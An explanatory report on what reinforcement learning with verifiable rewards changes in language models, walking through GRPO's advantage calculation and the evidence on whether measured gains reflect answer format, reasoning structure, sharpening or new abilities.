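# What reinforcement learning changes in a language model: answer format, reasoning structure and knowledge

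## How is a language model trained with reinforcement learning?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make highly rated behaviour more likely. Since late 2024, AI developers have put a growing share of their computing power into RL on mathematics, programming and other tasks where a computer can check the result, and test scores have risen steeply. Researchers disagree about what the models learn from it. A higher score can come from a better-presented answer, a better-organised solution, a new ability or better recall of facts, and it is not obvious from the training procedure which of these has happened.

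### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log P(token | all earlier tokens) over the training text (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This formula doesn't measure truth or usefulness, but knowing facts, grammar and how people work through problems helps to predict text, so the model learns a good deal of each.

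The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given a question about the capital of France might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, extending a list of questions, even if it has learned that the answer is Paris. A useless reply from a base model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge, which complicates comparisons of a model before and after training.

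Developers often add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and RL. The model still predicts the next token, but on selected data, often mathematics, code and step-by-step reasoning. A model that has been through this stage already has many problem-solving habits when RL begins.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same kind of loss on questions paired with answers that somebody wrote or chose in advance, and the model learns to imitate those answers. When the answers come from a stronger model, this is called distillation. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed datasets that researchers had built from the outputs of one strong reasoning model. The datasets ranged from about 1,000 examples to 1.4 million, and most builders checked the answers and discarded worked solutions that reached a wrong one. Distillation can show the student model steps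 that it would never have written itself. In the kind of RL this report covers, the model learns from its own attempts.

The results of those attempts also depend on how the program chooses each token. In greedy decoding it always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. In sampling it draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so answers can differ between runs. Suppose a model has reached "58 + 19 =" and gives 67 a probability of 0.5 and the correct answer, 77, a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding is wrong every time, while sampling is right four times in ten on average. If training swaps the two probabilities, the greedy score on this question rises from 0 to 100%, although the model has changed only slightly. For this reason researchers often also report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k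 sampled answers is correct.

### One update, step by step

In the RL that made chatbots popular, people compared answers, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which ones they would like. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that network with a program called a verifier. Lambert and his collaborators coined the term in the autumn of 2024. The verifier compares the final answer with a reference answer for mathematics and runs tests for code. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define the usual reward as 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. Training aims to maximize the average reward.

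Lambert uses the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", to which the answer is 77. The current model might sample eight complete answers, or rollouts, each with its working and a final number inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that makes the number easy for the verifier to find and extract. If two rollouts give 77, each receives a reward of 1, and the other six receive 0. Of those six, one might count 1 as a prime and get 78, another might leave out 19 and get 58, and the rest might make other mistakes.

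The most common way of turning such rewards into an update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compares each rollout with the others for the same question. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give the advantage of a rollout as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the example, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The two correct rollouts lie 0.75 above it and the six wrong ones 0.25 below, so the variance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Some definitions of the standard deviation divide by seven instead of eight, which gives +1.62 and −0.54 and changes only the scale. The advantages in a group always sum to zero.

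If rewards are 0 or 1 and a share p of the group is correct, the rule gives a correct rollout √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)).

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes and rare failures a large weight in training. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops this division because it favours questions that nearly all or nearly none of the rollouts get right. Dropping it also weakens the signal from hard questions with a single success, which may be the most instructive ones.

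In the last step, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update also reinforces a pointless detour in a correct rollout, and it makes seven good steps less probable if they appear in a wrong rollout with one slip. Over many questions, these accidental effects should average out, leaving the model more likely to produce whatever tends to accompany correct answers, which may be sound reasoning, although the procedure doesn't require it to be.

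To keep changes small, GRPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the rollout, and stops pushing the probability further once the ratio has moved far enough in the desired direction. Many recipes also penalise the model for moving away from a reference copy, though Lambert reports that a number of later reasoning models dropped this penalty to allow more exploration. The updated model then writes new rollouts, and the cycle repeats. This training is called on-policy because the model learns from rollouts written by its current version or by one from a few updates ago.

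### When there is nothing to learn from

If all eight rollouts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean. Every advantage is then zero, so the rewards give no signal for updating the model. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes this constant in its definition of the advantage.

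So a question is useful only if the model sometimes gets it right and sometimes wrong. According to Lambert, many developers sample perhaps 16 answers to each candidate question before training and keep the questions that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time. If the model solves a question once in ten attempts, a group of 16 answers has about an 81% chance of including a correct one. If it solves the question once in a thousand attempts, the chance falls to 1.6%, and nearly all the computing spent on the question is wasted.

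This is the main reason to suspect that RLVR can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. But the model changes during training, so a solution that was too improbable to sample at the start may become likely enough once the model is reliable at easier problems.

### Rewards for format, and a simpler alternative

Some training methods add a second reward for layout. Guo and colleagues rewarded their model for placing its reasoning between a pair of tags, and added this format reward to the accuracy reward with equal weight. As a result, even a group with no correct answer can change the model. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong, but two of them use the tags properly. The total rewards are again two ones and six zeros, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, but they now depend only on whether a rollout uses the tags properly.

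An accuracy reward is partly a format reward, even when there is no separate reward for format. If the answer extractor reads only the text inside `\boxed{}`, a rollout that reaches the correct answer, 77, but states it in an ordinary sentence scores 0. Some researchers have therefore trained models on format alone to see how much of the usual gain appears.

Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) is a simpler method related to GRPO. The model samples several answers to each question, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model is trained on the rest with ordinary SFT. Lambert, who calls the general method rejection sampling and describes it mainly with a reward model as the filter, puts the usual number of samples at 10 to 30 or more per prompt. In the example with the primes, RFT would imitate the two correct rollouts and ignore the other six, whereas GRPO would also make those six less likely.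 On an easy question where all eight rollouts are correct, RFT still imitates them, while GRPO gets no signal. Both methods start from the model's own correct answers, so comparing them helps show how much training against wrong answers and continually sampling new rollouts contribute.

### Four things that training might change

If a model now correctly answers a question it used to get wrong, at least four different changes could be responsible. The table gives an example of each for the question about primes and for a factual question.

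| What changed | "What is the sum of all primes less than 20?" | "Who was US president in 2006?" |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The model already reached 77 but left it in mid-sentence; now it puts it in the box. | It already gave the right name but ran on into other text; now it stops. |
| Reasoning structure | It used to guess a total; now it lists the primes, adds them in order and checks the list. | It used to name somebody at once; now it goes through recent presidents and their terms first. |
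| Skill | It used to slip when adding two-digit numbers; now it gets 58 + 19 right. | It used to misjudge whether a year falls between two others; now it does not. |
| Parametric knowledge | Its weights did not hold the fact that 1 is not a prime; now they do. | Its weights did not hold George W. Bush's dates in office; now they do. |

The example in the format row is realistic. Lambert gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline for gambling regulation and a note on what kind of year 2009 was. A strict marking program might well have failed that answer because of its format, even though the model had given the correct name.

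The reward goes from 0 to 1 in each of these cases, so the training score can't distinguish them, but other measurements can, at least roughly. If most of the gain disappears when someone re-marks the old answers by hand, it came from format. If the untrained model does as well when the prompt lays out a plan, the gain probably came from reasoning structure. Testing two-digit addition by itself isolates that skill, and asking for a fact in several ways gives some idea of whether the weights hold it.

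These categories overlap somewhat. Checking one's work is part of reasoning structure, but it is of little use without the skill to recognise an error. Facts are the hardest to classify, because a model may have learned a fact and still fail to produce it when asked directly. A longer chain of reasoning could help the model recall the fact, and to an observer this would look very much like learning something new. In the arithmetic question, a model that does not remember the total can work it out in steps, but in the factual question, steps help only if the relevant facts are already in the weights.

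### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the question it raised

In January 2025, DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues trained it by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, with no SFT beforehand. They prompted the model only to give a reasoning process followed by an answer, each in its own tags. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question.

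On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the revised paper. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats the figure that circulated in early 2025, 71.0%. Taking the most common answer among several samples raised the score to 86.7%.

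The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly rechecked its steps and tried alternatives. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in these passages, which Guo and colleagues called an "aha moment". Some of the text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Length alone is an uncertain sign of better reasoning. Lambert points out that the way standard GRPO averages over tokens introduces a length-related bias, which can by itself lead a model to overthink.

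DeepSeek-R1, the finished product, had a longer training sequence: SFT on a few thousand examples, RL, another round of SFT on filtered outputs, and RL again. Recipes have since become more elaborate. Lambert describes 2026 models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 whose developers train nine or more specialists separately and then distil them into one model. The effect of RL is very hard to isolate in products like these. It is easier to isolate in R1-Zero, which went from pretraining to RL without fine-tuning on worked solutions in between, and many later experiments copied this set-up for that reason.

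Guo and colleagues described the outcome as "self-evolution" and wrote that the model had developed advanced strategies without being explicitly taught them. In their appendix, however, they wrote that the pretraining data contained a large amount of mathematics and code, so V3-Base had already seen much written reasoning and could generate plausible candidate solutions for RL to pick out and improve. Some web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek had not added them on purpose. V3-Base might therefore have been able to check and revise its work before RL began.

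Yue and colleagues ask whether RLVR gives models new reasoning abilities, as RL did for programs that play games such as Go, or makes use of patterns that the base model already has. The AIME result fits either answer. V3-Base was already right in nearly one attempt out of six before any RL, and this average does not show whether the model was unable to solve the problems it missed or just seldom solved them.

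## What are the competing accounts, and what does each predict?

Researchers have proposed five main accounts of what RL adds. Three concern what changes. RL may teach the format of an answer, teach the model when to use reasoning steps it already has, or improve its access to stored facts. The other two concern whether the model gains new abilities. RL may only sharpen the base model, making answers it already gives occasionally much more probable, or it may build abilities the base model lacked. Several of these accounts can be true of the same model. For example, a model that learns to put its answers in a box has learned a format, but probably one that the base model already used occasionally.

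### Format, and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The format account predates RLVR and goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and later training teaches it which formats to use when talking to people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant. To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without RL. On 300 test prompts, people rated its answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, the leading model of the time, in 43% of cases.

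That experiment tested SFT, and its judges rated answers by preference. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) measured correctness instead. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples and classified the remaining errors. Formatting errors mostly levelled off after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling. They also trained one model on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K model solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA model's answers in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K model's in 0.24%, so preference ratings can fail to reflect a large difference in mathematical ability.

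Raghavendra and colleagues called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They did not settle whether the models had learned to reason better or to apply reasoning they already had.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced "knowledge" and "capabilities" with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it can use the model's weights. This length includes any training data or extra weights in the program. Programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Reaching a pretrained model's best performance could take megabytes or gigabytes, but after post-training a far shorter program reached the same performance. On this measure, pretraining makes the performance possible and post-training shortens the program needed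 to reach it, so post-training does more than teach style.

The format account of RLVR is narrower. On this account, training teaches a model to write its answer where the answer extractor can read it. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, defines the format gain as the part of an improvement that disappears when both models' outputs are marked using the same extractor, one that can read answers in a box or in ordinary text. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) argues for a milder version, in which short training mostly teaches formatting and longer training adds some reasoning. Another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy under lenient marking from 30.0% to 40.8%.

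Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, argue the opposite, that SFT supplies the form and RL finds reasoning that works. They trained a small model, OLMo-2-1B, on GSM8K and counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was correct. After SFT on correct solutions, which already taught the layout, the model solved 43.6% of problems, and GRPO then raised this to 60.7%. If RL taught only format, it should have added little at that point. GRPO reached 69.3% even when the SFT data was just eight three-line sums with wrong answers, compared with 35.0% without SFT. This is strong evidence against a pure format account for this model, though RL may have been sharpening reasoning that the model had picked up in pretraining.

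### When to reason, and access to facts

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) state the second account in their title, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They argue that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning mechanisms, such as checking a result or backtracking, rather than the mechanisms themselves. They steered base models towards particular mechanisms at moments chosen with the help of the trained models. This closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base models and models trained by RL, but only 11% of the gap for distilled models. They infer that imitating a stronger model teaches new mechanisms.

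An improvement in timing can't easily explain gains on tasks where the model writes no reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions immediately, and removed test questions about any fact in the training data. The average relative gain in accuracy was still about 27%. The researchers conclude that the facts were already in the weights and that RL moved the right answers from the improbable tail of the model's output to the top, which is in effect sharpening applied to memory.

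### Sharpening or new abilities?

Yue and colleagues, the best-known proponents of sharpening, found that base models often catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view after they varied the pretraining data and found that RL tended to amplify patterns already established in pretraining.

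On the other side, Guo and colleagues wrote of "self-evolution" in R1-Zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found mostly sharpening, but it cites Liu and colleagues, who developed a long RL recipe called ProRL, as arguing that RL can substantially expand reasoning in areas where the base model was not already well trained. Yuan and colleagues (2025) support this side with experiments in which models that knew two operations separately learned through RL to combine them.

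### The mathematics of sharpening

Sharpening has an exact form in an idealised version of RL. Let p₀ be the base model's probability for an answer and q the trained model's. Training seeks the q that maximises

average reward − β × KL(q ‖ p₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(q/p₀) over the trained model's own answers. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as q moves away from p₀. β sets the size of the penalty for this divergence.

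Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive the best policy with a standard method, Lagrange multipliers, but the idea is simple. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires reward − β log(q/p₀) to have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

q(answer) = p₀(answer) × exp(reward/β) / Z

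where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is therefore the base model with each answer reweighted according to its reward.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the odds of being correct by exp(1/β). With β = 0.2, this factor is e⁵, or about 148. A base model that is correct 2% of the time has odds of 2 to 98, which become about 297 to 98, a probability of 75%.

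| Base model's chance of a correct answer | Best policy with β = 0.2 | Best policy with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 13% | over 99.9% |
| one in a million | 0.015% | 99.8% |
| one in a billion | 0.000015% | 33% |
| zero | zero | zero |

With a penalty of β = 0.2, a one-in-a-billion chance of success stays negligible. A weaker penalty would raise it dramatically in theory, but the formula describes the best policy and does not guarantee that training will find it. GRPO needs to sample successes, and R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million rollouts in its whole training run. If each had had a one-in-a-billion chance of success, the chance of even one success would have been about 0.5%.

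If the base model gives an answer zero probability, the trained model must do the same, because any multiple of zero is zero. The penalty also prevents any increase, since log(q/p₀) becomes infinite if the trained model gives that answer a probability above zero.

Real training departs from the ideal in other ways. As Wu and colleagues show, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, so pass@k could never fall for any k. Yet they found trained models that could no longer solve some problems that the base model could. The formula also treats each question separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them, so reinforcing a success on one question can change the answers to others. Some recipes also omit the penalty. The formula explains well why rare answers can become common, but it doesn't strictly limit what RL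 can do.

### What is within reach?

A language model's last step, the softmax, turns scores into a positive probability for every token. Any finite text can therefore appear, unless the sampling rules exclude it, for example by allowing only the most probable tokens. In this strict sense, a base model can produce nearly any text. But a text of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a chance of about one in 10³⁰¹, which is too small for it ever to be sampled in practice.

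So "within reach" has to mean within reach in a given number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability s, then the probability of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If s is one in a thousand, that probability is about 10% for 100 attempts and about 99% for 5,000. Even a long run of failures doesn't show that s is zero. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about one in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

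Li and Liu call the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce its accessible support. The relevant budgets include sampling, search, optimisation and how far training may move the model from its starting point. Training that makes behaviour inside this set more reliable is elicitation, and training that brings new behaviour into the set is creation. Li and Liu distinguish four situations:

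- The model already produces the behaviour regularly, and training stabilises it.
- The behaviour is rare but turns up in repeated sampling, and training amplifies it.
- The behaviour lies behind a barrier, a series of improbable intermediate steps that ordinary sampling seldom gets through. Search, tools or rewards for partial progress may help the model across.
- The base model gives the behaviour no probability at all, and only new information or a different learning process can help.

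On this view, the name of a training method doesn't determine whether it creates a capability or only elicits one. SFT on solutions found by a search program could create a capability, and RL that stays close to the base model may only elicit one. This seems right, and it clears up a good deal of confusion in the debate. But accessible support has no single agreed measurement, as Li and Liu acknowledge, so two researchers with different sampling budgets could classify the same improvement differently.

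### A difference of kind or of degree?

The best evidence for a difference of degree comes from *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained small models from scratch on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures it is better to switch to another tool. When the pretraining games showed this switch in only one of 232 such decisions, no RL run learned it on the standard budget. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs did. Success depended on the expected number of groups containing at least one success with the new tool, which the researchers could calculate before training. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning the switch, though that figure is specific to their puzzles and training recipe.

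The results were still mostly all-or-nothing. Of 210 runs near or below the threshold, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 learned it for some. A gradual change in the odds of success can therefore produce what looks like a sudden new ability.

What a model learns from RL also depends on how the reward is designed. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that produced a target string about 0.5% of the time. A reward for exact matches failed to teach it the string, but a reward that gave partial credit for close matches raised the rate to nearly 50%. The paper presents this as a challenge to the idea that RL merely selects from what the base model can do, which goes too far because a few hundred samples from the base model would probably have included the string. The result does show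 that a particular training set-up can fail to teach a behaviour that is easy to find by sampling.

Qu adds a second measurement, which brings back something like a difference in kind. Two models may both have almost no chance of solving a problem, one because it can't combine steps it performs well separately, the other because it can't perform one of the steps. Practice at combining steps might help the first model, while the second probably needs new training data. Qu treats both measurements as continuous, with no sharp boundaries.

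The difference between eliciting an ability and creating one looks like a matter of degree, because no particular probability of success marks the point where an ability begins to exist. But a low probability can have different kinds of causes, and the cause determines what would raise it. A claim that RL created an ability therefore means little without the number of attempts the base model got and some evidence of what that model was missing.

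### Telling the accounts apart

Studies commonly find that the base model catches up with the trained model when it gets enough attempts. This fits sharpening, better timing and better access to facts equally well, so other observations separate these accounts better. The finding can also mislead, because a model given thousands of attempts will guess some short answers by luck, as Qu notes.

| Account | Observations that would support it | Observations that would count against it |
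|---|---|---|
| RL teaches format | Most of the gain disappears when one extractor reads answers wherever they appear; rewarding layout alone produces most of the gain | The gain survives re-marking; a model that has already learned the layout still improves a lot |
| RL teaches when to use existing reasoning | The base model recovers most of the gain when something prompts it to check, backtrack or set a subgoal at the right moments | The base model can't carry out these steps even when prompted; similar gains appear where the model writes no reasoning |
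| RL sharpens the base model | Accuracy on one attempt rises sharply, but the base model solves the same problems by valid reasoning when it gets many attempts | The trained model keeps a clear lead even at very large numbers of attempts |
| RL improves access to stored facts | Recall improves for facts absent from the RL data, and the base model sometimes gives the same answers | Only facts in the RL data improve; the trained model recalls facts that pretraining could not have supplied |
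| RL builds new abilities | The trained model solves problems that the base model fails in thousands of attempts, and the new method works on unfamiliar problems | More attempts let the base model solve them the same way; the gain is limited to problems like those in training |

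## How much of a measured gain is only answer format?

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the answer extractor, a program that searches the model's text for a final answer, removes details such as dollar signs and spaces, and compares the result with the answer key. If RL changes where a model writes its answers, the score can rise even if the answers stay the same. The measured share of a gain due to this effect ranges from almost none to nearly all, depending on the model, the prompt and the extractor.

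### How a correct answer can score zero

Extractors follow simple rules, which differ between code libraries. Some read only the last `\boxed{}` in the text. Others require a line such as "Answer: B", or a number after four hash signs. More lenient ones take the last number in the response. Suppose a model answers the question about primes with "The sum is 77, from 8 primes." That is correct, but an extractor that reads only boxes finds nothing and one that takes the last number gets 8, so both mark the answer wrong. Lenient rules can also err in the model's favour, by picking up a correct number that the model didn't give as its final answer.

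Evaluators can instead score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, which requires no extractor. But Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases of reasoning models and found that developers had used generated text for at least 13 of the 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside mathematics and code.

### The same outputs, marked twice

Lyu measured the effect on models that anyone can download. To isolate RL, the study used only models trained by RL directly from a named base model, without fine-tuning or distillation in between. Seven pairs of base and RL models qualified, and four showed a clear gain on multiple-choice tests. The RL models in those four pairs all came from SimpleRL, a project that trained open base models on mathematics. Three started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and one from Mistral-7B.

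Each model answered up to 500 questions from each of three tests outside mathematics: ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version with up to ten options). One prompt asked for the letter in a box and another did not. Lyu then marked the saved outputs with extractors copied from public code, and again with one fixed extractor for both the base and RL models. The fixed extractor accepted a letter in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", alone on a line, or after "option" or "choice". If it found none of these, the question counted as wrong. It found an answer in 87% of outputs from the base models and 88% from the RL models, so it did not clearly favour either group.

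The two markings give three quantities:

reported gain = RL model's accuracy − base model's accuracy, both read by the public extractor

format gain = reported gain − the gain read by the fixed extractor

format share = format gain / reported gain

On one ARC-Challenge question, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s," while its RL-trained version put B in a box. Both answers were correct, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers marked the first one wrong. Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the measured gain from RL was 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 with the fixed one. The difference of 20.8 points, or 68% of the larger gain, came from answer format.

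Even 9.8 points is probably too high. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs but in only seven of the RL model's. In 43 of those 56, the base model had given the correct answer in a form that the fixed extractor does not accept, usually by writing out the whole option on its own line. The other public extractors disagreed widely about the same outputs:

| Extractor | Gain from RL on the same ARC-Challenge outputs |
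|---|---|
| simple-evals (needs a line such as "Answer: B") | −1.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math (box first, then letters in the text) | +1.0 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | +9.8 |
| MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero (last box) | +30.6 |

The first row shows a loss because neither prompt specified an "Answer:" line and the RL model had switched to boxed answers. Across all the pairs, tests and prompts, the largest and smallest gains measured with public extractors on the same outputs differed by a median of 15 points, which is more than many published improvements.

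### The pooled result

Lyu treated each combination of model pair, test, prompt and extractor as one comparison and pooled the 46 that had a clearly positive reported gain and enough readable answers. The average reported gain was 22.5 points, of which 4.0 remained under the fixed extractor, so answer format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. The 95% interval of 77 to 87% reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

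The cause was mostly a change in where the models wrote their answers. Among outputs with a readable answer, 27% from the base models and 58% from the RL models contained a boxed answer. Most of the base models' other answers were in ordinary sentences. On open-ended mathematics problems, both kinds of model boxed 96 to 97% of their readable answers, and there was almost no format gain with the box-only extractors.

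The format share was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, compared with 86% when it didn't. Including every comparison with a non-zero reported gain lowered the share to 75%. To check the fixed extractor, Lyu had two language models read 2,720 responses without seeing the answer key or knowing which model had written each one, and a third model settled their disagreements. Their readings gave a format share of 77%. Where the extractor had found a letter, they agreed with it 98.6% of the time. Where it had found nothing, they often found an answer, and those answers were correct more often for the RL models, so RL got slightly more credit. The sample was too small to show whether 77% and 82% really differ, and no person has checked the readings.

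### Where the 82% does not apply

The pooled figure of 82% comes from one family of RL models with 7 billion parameters, and the three Qwen pairs account for nearly all of the gain. It also depends on Lyu's decision to apply extractors that read the box first to multiple-choice tests for which the extractors' own libraries do not use them. Almost all of the gain appeared with these extractors. With the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also reads letters in the text, the format share was 56%. The pooled figure is therefore not an estimate of the format share of any published gain. SimpleRL-Zoo, for example, reported an 18.6-point gain on MMLU for one of these models, but it used a different prompt and a different way of sampling answers.

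The result was very different for a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with an RL recipe called DAPO, which had a format share of 2.1% (interval −18.5 to 19.9%). The base model already boxed 99% of its answers when the prompt asked for it, and the RL model boxed only 15% when the prompt didn't ask, so RL had changed the layout much less. Lyu had declared beforehand that a share below 40% for this pair would limit the main finding to models of 7B and below. That limit is sensible, but this pair also differs in its training recipe, and one pair can't show whether size was the reason.

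A fixed extractor can also make a comparison unfair if it finds one model's answers much more reliably than the other's. In a small trial with Llama-3.1-8B, RL moved answers away from where the extractor looked. The extractor found an answer in 90% of the base model's ARC-Challenge outputs but only 68% of the RL model's. Across 100 questions from two tests, the measured score fell by 19 points after RL, although the RL model was slightly more accurate among the answers the extractor could read.

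### Format gains in mathematics

Lyu found almost no format gain in open-ended mathematics because those base models already put their answers in boxes. The gain can be very large when the starting model seldom uses the expected layout. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained instruction-following models with 100 steps of GRPO and tested them on GSM8K. Their strict extractor accepted only a number after four hash signs, while a lenient one took the last number in the response if it found no such number.

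| Starting model and prompt | Strict score before and after RL | Part due to the narrowing gap between extractors | Gain under the lenient extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, default prompt | 11.1 → 75.4% | 59.7 points | 4.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reworded prompt | 54.4 → 74.5% | 16.1 | 3.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, default prompt | 10.2 → 41.5% | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, default prompt | 77.7 → 91.6% | 14.1 | −0.2 |
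| OLMo-2-7B, default prompt (one of three runs) | 65.6 → 85.4% | 15.8 | 4.1 |

Rewording the prompt raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score before RL by 43 points, about two-thirds of what RL had seemed to add. It hardly changed the gain under the lenient extractor, which suggests that this gain is a better measure of what the model learned. The measure is still imperfect, because the last number in a response may not be the answer. In three settings, Chang and colleagues also had people identify the final answers in responses, and the strict extractor again overstated the improvement.

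A model trained to use one answer format may keep using it when the user asks for another. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to put its answers in boxes, then asked it to put them after four hash signs. It had followed this instruction in 95% of responses before the training. That rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five training runs, and nearly all the responses that ignored the request used a box instead. In the fifth run, the rate rose slightly. The same training can therefore raise a model's score with one answer extractor and lower it with another.

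### Rewarding format alone

Re-marking shows how much of a gain comes from where the answers appear. Another test is to train a model with a reward for format alone. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards*. According to Lyu, rewarding the model just for producing a box raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers.

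Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, compared a model trained on format alone with one trained on correctness. The format reward was 1 if the answer had the expected layout and contained valid mathematical notation, and 0 otherwise. The format-only model matched the other for about the first 15 steps, and Xin and colleagues attribute about 85% of this early improvement to format. After that, the format-only model barely improved, even after 100 steps. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* describes a similar order inside a model, where features linked to layout change first.

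To get past the plateau, Xin and colleagues added a reward for length, still without using any correct answers. It rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. This discourages both bare guesses and responses that ramble until they hit the limit. A response with the wrong layout can get at most 0 in total. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems, and its last column divides the format-only gain by the gain from rewarding correctness.

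| Starting model | Before RL | Correctness reward | Format only | Format and length | Format-only share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 13.7% | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after mid-training | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% | 59% |
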